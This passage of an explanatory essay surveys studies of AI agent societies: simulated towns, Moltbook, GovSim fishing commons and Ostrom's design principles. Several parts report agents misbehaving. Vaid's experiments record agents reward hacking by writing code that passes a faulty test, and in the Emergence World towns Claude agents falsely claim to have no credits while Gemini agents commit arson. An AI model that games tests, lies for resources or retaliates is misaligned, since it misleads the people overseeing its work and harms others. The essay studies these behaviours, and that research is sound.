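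Li's percentages are therefore unreliable, but human control of posts is still a problem for studies of Moltbook. Feng and colleagues treat Moltbook as a forum without human participants, as do Li and colleagues. If owners wrote some of the complaints about token posts, the agents did less to enforce norms than they seemed to. Human control could also hide influence between agents, because an owner who dictates posts overrides whatever the agent has picked up from other agents.

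### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten AI agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days, with no human users. The towns differed only in the models the agents ran on. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth used a mix. Each agent had a role, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, and a store of energy that ran down. Agents needed credits to recharge, and earned them by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved credits. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it.

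The agents had a short constitution that set out their duties, and they could add to it if 70% voted in favour. The rules banned violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. They could report crimes at a police station, but *Guardrails Between Agents* notes that reports had no effect and nobody was ever punished for a crime.

| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Voting | Articles added to the constitution | Recorded offences |
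|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate, with real disagreement | 12 | 5.3% of actions |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Little, mostly in favour | 0 | 4.6% of actions |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | None | 0 | 0.4% of actions |
| Mixed | 3 | The most, with about half in favour | 15 | 237 in total |

Akkil and colleagues publish only one run of each town. They say that they ran each town several times and that the general outcome was the same, but they don't say how many times. An early fight or alliance among ten agents could shape the rest of the run. The contrast between ten survivors and none may well be typical of the models, but smaller differences could be due to chance.

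The towns had the same rules, roles and incentives, so the differences between them probably come from the models. For example, the Claude agents' votes had a 98% approval rate, which their instructions can't explain, because their prompt told them to weigh each proposal critically and not to vote for everything. Ten copies of one model are likely to find the same proposals sensible, and LLM agents also tend to follow a majority, which may strengthen the effect. The agents may therefore have agreed from the start, rather than come to share values as a community. Nobody in their town committed a violent crime, so the run also doesn't show whether the other agents would have done anything about one.

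The Claude agents did break other rules, and their shared restraint clearly didn't extend to honesty about money. Their town had 18 confirmed cases of an agent begging for credits and falsely claiming to have none, more than any other town. These came from only a few episodes, because a plea sent to five agents counted as five cases.

The instructions also made violence more likely. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to do so, though it also said violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role called for "physical confrontations". The experiment therefore shows how each model handled instructions that conflicted with the rules, which may differ from how it would behave in a town where it had no reason to fight.

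### A Claude agent among arsonists

In the mixed town, two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences. One of the Claude agents, Kade, committed three. Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the town library, and on the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Kade had committed no offences in the all-Claude town.

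Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms around it. A simpler explanation is that Kade was provoked. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the all-Claude town, and Kade might have retaliated there too if someone had. Kade also stole only from the agent that had harmed it, whereas an agent that had adopted its neighbours' norms would be more likely to steal from anyone. The other Claude agent in the mixed town committed no offences.

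Grok agents seemed to change more, with offences falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But the 4.6% covers ten characters and the 0.4% only three. Flora and the conflict mediator, who were fighting within hours in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed one. A fair test would compare the same characters in both towns.

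The mixed town also produced something closer to a group. The two Claude agents wrote a series of research posts that cited one another, and one of them built a brick monument to agents that had died. When only three agents were left, they planned to recruit a fourth, passed a protocol for welcoming it, and published a letter to it, but the new agent never appeared. The survivors had begun to define membership, though a single case can't show how often agents would do this.

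### How cheating spreads

Agents can also form groups that nobody wanted. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a group even though they were meant to work separately, and about 700 of them joined a harmful project. Those numbers alone can't show whether the agents persuaded one another or responded in the same way to the same task. To find out, a researcher has to control what each agent sees of the others.

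*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions for each experiment before running it. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code that gave the wrong answer that the test required.

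Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could see its teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This doesn't prove that seeing a cheat led agents to cheat, because teammates worked on the same problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on than others.

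Vaid therefore planted records that differed in only one respect, such as the number of accepted cheats, and showed them to agents with the same model, problem and rules. Because Vaid chose which record each agent saw, the agents' own choices or earlier similarities could not explain differences in their behavior. This control makes the evidence causal, and studies of Moltbook lack it.

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
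|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Both the code and its label affected whether agents copied a cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of Luna agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, about a third of the agents that saw a rejected cheat still cheated.

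Vaid compares the result to people's tendency to follow what others in their group do. But agents may have responded more to the automatic check than to their teammates. Of 68 agents that worked alone and had no cheat to copy, 30 cheated after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, all 84 agents copied it, and 72 of 84 did so when the same cheat was presented as their own earlier attempt. Most of the effect therefore didn't require a group, because an agent can learn from any accepted cheat what works and can infer that it is allowed.

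The habit of cheating also depended on the conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. The models had not changed, so the agents had not acquired a lasting value.

Vaid also tested larger networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and nothing in the record showed whether the system had accepted its code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker than the ones with planted records, because Vaid placed only the first cheat and the others arose on their own. Agents also cheated more after seeing honest neighbours fail the test, which could have added to the spread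 of cheating. On a second problem, no agent cheated.

Warnings from honest agents could stop the spread. With one cheat in the record and no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A plain note that the test was faulty had about the same effect on the same model, with 81% cheating. The warnings may therefore have worked because they contained useful information rather than because a teammate disapproved, so they are not clear evidence of a group enforcing its rule.

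One model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials, never copied it, and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result may not hold for other tasks or versions. If every agent on a team would report faulty tests whatever its teammates did, the team would have no norm of honesty in Bicchieri's sense, even though it would look as if it had a strong one. Its members would just have learned the same rule separately.

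## Can lasting groups be designed?

People who start a group can choose its rules, though not everything about its members. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for rules that last by studying communities that share fisheries, forests, pastures or irrigation water. Whatever one user takes is gone for the others, so each has a reason to take too much. Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere that had kept such resources from running out without a government or private owner in control, which many scholars had assumed was impossible. Their rules differed, but she identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to have.

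### Ostrom's eight principles

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members benefit in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check both the resource and its users. The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start mild and grow with the seriousness or number of offences.
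6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities accept the group's right to make its own rules.
8. Small groups belong to larger ones, and each level handles the matters that arise at its own scale.

The acequias of the Taos Valley in New Mexico are irrigation ditches that farming communities have shared since the time of Spanish rule. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes how several of the principles work there. When water is plentiful, members receive water and owe upkeep in proportion to their land. In a drought, the communities instead make sure that every member gets enough to survive. Farmers irrigate one section of land after another, so everyone can see who is taking water, and monitoring takes little extra effort. Communities can take disputes with each other to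 court, and some court agreements from more than a hundred years ago are still the basis for sharing water.

### How the principles held up

Cox and colleagues collected 91 studies that evaluated the principles and scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.7. Most of the criticism came from nine theoretical studies, which averaged 2.3.

They also examined 77 individual cases, noting which principles each community followed and whether it had managed its resource successfully. They split each of three principles into two. For each principle, the table counts only the cases with enough information about it.

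| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4a. Monitors are at work | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
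| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Outsiders accept the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested groups | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle was associated with success, although the link for nested groups could more easily be due to chance. Having monitors who answer to the users had one of the strongest links to success. In one Nepalese forest, villagers hired, paid and supervised the guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards and villagers had no say over them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber.

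Cox and colleagues recommended keeping the first two principles split, as in the table. They would divide the fourth differently, into monitoring the users and monitoring the resource, because each often mattered on its own. They left the other five as Ostrom wrote them.

These counts can't show that following the principles causes success. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers tended to hire guards when a forest was already in trouble. A community that is falling apart may also stop monitoring, which would make monitoring look more useful than it is. Many of the cases also lacked information on several of the principles.

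Some critics think the principles are too rigid, especially the one about boundaries. Herders in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as the need arises. Other critics say trust can replace penalties. In one district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend their time reaching agreement about water rather than imposing sanctions.

*Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (Wilson, Ostrom and Cox, 2013) extended the principles from resource users to groups in general. By then, computer scientists had begun testing them on software agents.

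### Turning principles into software

An electronic institution is a software environment that defines which roles agents can hold, which actions each role allows, what obligations those actions create, and what happens to agents that don't meet them. In an electronic auction, for example, a buyer may bid only while a sale is open. The winner must then pay, and the software suspends anyone who doesn't. Marc Esteva and colleagues developed a language called ISLANDER for describing such institutions and a program called AMELI for running them.

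In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) wrote Ostrom's first six principles as formal rules. They distinguish between what an agent is able to do, has the power to do, and is permitted to do. An outsider may be able to send in a vote, but the institution ignores the vote because the outsider has no power to vote. A gatekeeper may have the power to expel any member but permission to expel only repeat offenders. If it expels someone else, the expulsion takes effect, but the gatekeeper has broken a rule.

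Software can cancel an invalid vote just by not counting it. It can't do the same when a member takes too much water, because the water is gone. The institution then needs monitoring and penalties. In plain pseudocode, the rule for penalties and appeals that Pitt and colleagues tested looks roughly like this:

```
when a monitor reports that member A took more than its share:
    offences[A] = offences[A] + 1
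    if offences[A] is 3 or less:
        suspend A for 5 × offences[A] rounds
    otherwise:
        expel A

when A appeals against a suspension:
    if nobody had reported A in the previous 30 rounds:
        offences[A] = offences[A] − 1
        end the suspension
```

Members can also change some rules while the system is running. They can vote on how to divide the resource and on how to count those votes.

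Pitt and colleagues tested combinations of principles in a simulation with 100 members and 20 outsiders. The agents shared a resource that held up to 10,000 units and refilled at a varying rate. They ran each combination 100 times, for up to 500 rounds per run.

In the first test, all the members obeyed the rules but half the outsiders stole. With only a boundary between members and outsiders, the resource ran out in every run after about 140 rounds. When the institution also allocated shares and watched outsiders closely, about a fifth of the runs lasted more than twice as long. When members could also vote on how to allocate shares, every run reached the end.

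This is weaker evidence for letting members help make rules than it seems, because members voted every round, while the outside authority that otherwise chose the method did so only every 50 rounds. The benefit may have come from reacting quickly to shortages, which an attentive manager could also have done.

In the second test, half the members took up to 20% more than their share, and some members took the wrong amount by mistake.

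| Principles in use | Result |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The resource ran out before round 140 in four fifths of runs, and not long after round 300 in the rest |
| 1–4, with expulsion for a first offence | The resource rarely ran out, but the group expelled well over half its members |
| 1–5, with graduated penalties | The resource never ran out, and many more members stayed |
| 1–6, with appeals | The resource rarely ran out, and even more members stayed |

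Appeals kept honest members from losing their place over a mistake, but they also let off some deliberate cheats, which is why the resource occasionally ran out.

Each monitoring check on a member also used up 50 units of the resource. The next table shows how much the agents consumed in total, in thousands of units, when nobody made mistakes. The most they could have consumed was 2,002.

| Members checked each round | All members obey | Half the members take too much |
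|---|---|---|
| None | 1,987 | 606 |
| 1% | 1,829 | 734 |
| 10% | 405 | 1,306 |

Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are "necessary and sufficient" for lasting electronic institutions. Their results contradict the claim that the principles are necessary, because the obedient group did best with no monitoring, and checking 10% of its members each round used up the resource in every run. Whether the principles are sufficient is also doubtful, because the simulated agents responded to penalties as they were programmed to. The simulation is better evidence of how the rules interact than of whether agents with their own goals would follow them.

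### Rules that LLM agents are only told

LLM agents come with habits that no experimenter wrote for them. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had five agents share a lake in a simulation called GovSim. Each month, the agents privately decided how many tons of fish to catch and then talked about it. The remaining fish multiplied, unless the agents had caught so many that the stock collapsed. A game lasted up to 12 months.

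Most models failed, and even the best sustained the lake's fish stock in fewer than 54% of its games. Conversation was critical to the groups that succeeded. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to models that couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. Groups lasted longer when the experimenters did this reasoning for them, telling each agent how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink (the wording is in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025).

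The agents in GovSim could make promises, but nothing enforced those promises. Elections don't necessarily change this. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner and colleagues, 2026), agents elected leaders who set the agenda and steered the discussion, but each agent still decided how much to catch.

Written constitutions may not bind agents either. *Internal vs. External* compared groups that wrote their own constitution, groups that got one from an outside program, and groups that had none. Six agents played a public goods game for 40 rounds, and an overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds. The table shows the groups' average scores, which rose with productivity and survival and fell with free riding. The highest possible score was about 0.6.

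| Each token in the pot becomes | No constitution | Written by the agents | Written by the outside program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tokens | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1 token | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 tokens | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

Rules the agents wrote for themselves helped a little in every version, even though nothing enforced them. The outside program's rules helped most in the version it had developed them for, where tokens grew by half. But those rules called for contributing all ten tokens every round, which made no sense once the pot started to destroy value, a change that agents writing their own rules could see.

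In 30 discussions, including some about other games, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. The outside program's constitution included an instruction to do so, which partly explains why it did better in the original version. But that constitution was also just text that the agents read.

### Rules that software enforces

In a 2026 version of GovSim, agents can write laws that software carries out. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, describes how a proposal becomes law:

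1. An agent writes the law as a short program. It can limit catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts, or expel a member.
2. The software tries the law out on a copy of the game. It rejects laws that break basic rules, such as one that creates fish from nothing, and lets the author correct them.
3. The agents see a summary of the law and its immediate effects, and vote.
4. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

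Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish per round. An agent that caught fewer had to use its savings, and it dropped out when those were gone. After each catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. A group succeeded if it reached the end without anyone starving, even if it had expelled some members. Rehm ran each version 40 times, five times with each of eight models.

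| Capacity of the lake | Largest catch it can sustain | Catch that five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce. They seemed to help when there were enough fish for everyone, but that result could be due to chance, given how many comparisons were made.

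The smallest lake could still feed four agents, so a group could have saved itself by expelling one member early. Agents often proposed this but rarely voted for it. Laws that would immediately expel a named member passed 1.6% of the time, compared with 35% for laws that limited catches.

Agents' votes on a law depended heavily on how the software presented it. Rehm asked agents to vote on different versions of a law that expelled a member. They approved it 8% of the time when the summary named the member to be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in some later round. Showing them the law's full code did not close the gap. Whoever designs the ballot can therefore influence which laws pass, even without a vote.

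Rehm also tried three changes on the smallest lake. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the success rate from 2.5% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting agents reason for longer raised it to 27.5%, but every successful group survived by losing members. Starting with a treasury of 100 fish also raised it to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The smallest lake fell seven fish short each round, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for the whole game if the agents passed laws to share it out. Taos farmers similarly stop dividing water by land in a drought and make sure everyone has enough.

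The software forced Rehm's agents to obey their laws, whereas the agents in *Internal vs. External* could ignore theirs. Neither experiment tested the same rule with and without enforcement, so they don't show how much of a rule's benefit comes from enforcing it. Enforcement also doesn't help if a group votes down the rule it needs.

### Who would write the rules for AI agents?

The agents in Rehm's experiment could pass only the kinds of law the software allowed, so Rehm had in effect written their constitution. Three proposals for larger populations of agents each give the power to write the constitution to different people.

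In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues propose institutions that AI agents can consult about what a community accepts. Suppose a retailer's agent chooses suppliers, and a local politician urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A retailers' association could set up a panel to write standards for such cases, with examples of how they apply. An agent that was still unsure could send its question to the institution, which would either ask a human jury or predict what a jury would decide.

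Democratic procedures would determine who sits on these panels and juries, as they do for courts, so AI developers couldn't choose the members. Other businesses and their agents would enforce the standards by refusing to deal with offenders. The scheme could be voluntary, but the retailers most willing to give in to politicians would have the least reason to join. A government could also make some standards compulsory.

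Ruan starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's view that a society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into four in the same way, then does so again, which gives 64 functions. The network of agents that run on OpenClaw, the software behind most Moltbook accounts, performed at most 19% of them, or about twelve. Most of these were technical, and none gave the network a basis in shared values.

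In Ruan's design, human values limit the rules that governing bodies can make, and those rules limit what agents can buy and sell. Programs on a blockchain could enforce some of the limits automatically. Ruan considered Ostrom's framework but found it too focused on particular sets of rules to show whether a society has everything it needs. The list of 64 functions is more complete, but less evidence supports it. A network with a low score lacks some of the functions on Parsons's list, but it may not need all of them to last. Ruan also concedes that agents may try to get around institutions instead of supporting them.

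*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes research on choosing norms by the values they promote. Researchers first learn what a value means to the people concerned. In one project, doctors at a Barcelona hospital label patient cases by whether a treatment promoted values such as patients' autonomy. An algorithm then looks for formulas that match the doctors' judgements. With a formula for each value, a program can simulate a group under different norms and pick the norms that score best. Osman's colleagues have used such formulas to choose tax rules in a simulated economy.

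The choice of formula for measuring fairness can decide the outcome. Suppose one tax rule would leave three people with 10, 30 and 50, and another would leave them 15, 15 and 60. The first rule is fairer if the formula measures the gap between richest and poorest, but the second is fairer if it measures how much the poorest person has. Whoever chooses the formula therefore has much of a lawmaker's power, even if everyone agrees that the group should value fairness.

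| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who can change them | How members leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Panels and juries that democratic procedures select | The same bodies, as new cases arise | Businesses can stay out of voluntary schemes but not compulsory ones |
| Ruan | Governing bodies, within limits based on human values | Governing bodies, as long as they respect those values | Owners can disconnect their agents |
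| Osman | A program, using values it has learned from people | Whoever updates the values or the formulas | Osman doesn't discuss this |

### Members who can leave or start again

The main objection to using Ostrom's principles for AI agents is that an agent may be able to leave a group in seconds and come back under another name, while farmers in Taos can't take their land to another valley and their neighbours know who they are. Research on people gives this objection some support. Cox and colleagues cite the political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, who argued that Ostrom's groups succeeded because their members were "mutually vulnerable". A study of 48 irrigation communities in southern India found less cooperation where farmers had closer links to towns and markets, perhaps because they depended less on the shared water.

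The experiments with AI agents don't answer the objection, because their rules kept the problem it raises from arising. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, expelled members could never return. Rehm's agents could not move to another lake, and the agents in *Internal vs. External* stayed until the game ended or the overseer removed them.

Members who can take new names could escape graduated penalties. Suppose a cheat takes 20% more than its share each round, and monitors check 10% of members each round. On average, it cheats for ten rounds before anyone reports it, gaining two rounds' worth of its share. It then loses five rounds' worth to its first suspension. If it can return immediately under a new name, it keeps the gain and avoids the suspension. Every offence also counts as its first, so the penalties never grow. The group could treat all newcomers harshly, as in Friedman and Resnick's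 model, but it would lose some of the leniency that, in Pitt and colleagues' simulation, kept honest members from leaving.

Even an agent that keeps its name can take what it can and then move to another group. Expulsion is a serious threat only if the next group is worse or knows what the agent did. The reputation networks that Hadfield and colleagues propose would let other groups find out. A group could also require a deposit that it returns only to members who leave in good standing. In the example above, a deposit worth more than two rounds' share would make cheating unprofitable on average. If monitors checked only 1% of members, the deposit would have to be worth more than twenty rounds' share.

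Making it as hard as possible to leave a group would be a mistake. In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, most people moved to the group with sanctions, which they could do because they were free to leave the other one. People also need to be able to leave a group whose rules are cruel or useless.

Some rules work even if nobody knows who the members are. If software stops anyone from fishing once the total catch reaches 50, a lake with a capacity of 100 will last no matter how many names each agent uses. A limit of 10 fish per agent wouldn't protect it, because one agent could register three times and take 30. Even with the total limit, though, agents with several names could take more than their fair share. Without stable identities, a group can therefore protect a resource more easily than divide it fairly.

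A group can also apply the principles to the agents' owners, who can't disappear as easily. The members who vote, pay deposits and receive penalties would then be people or companies, and the group would have to trust them to control their agents.

Stable identities and deposits would not secure the seventh principle, a group's right to make its own rules. Pitt and colleagues' simulation had no outside authority that could interfere, but real AI agents depend on the companies that run their models and platforms. These companies can change how the agents behave without asking them. Moltbook's operators changed the instructions for its agents at least six times in the site's first six weeks.
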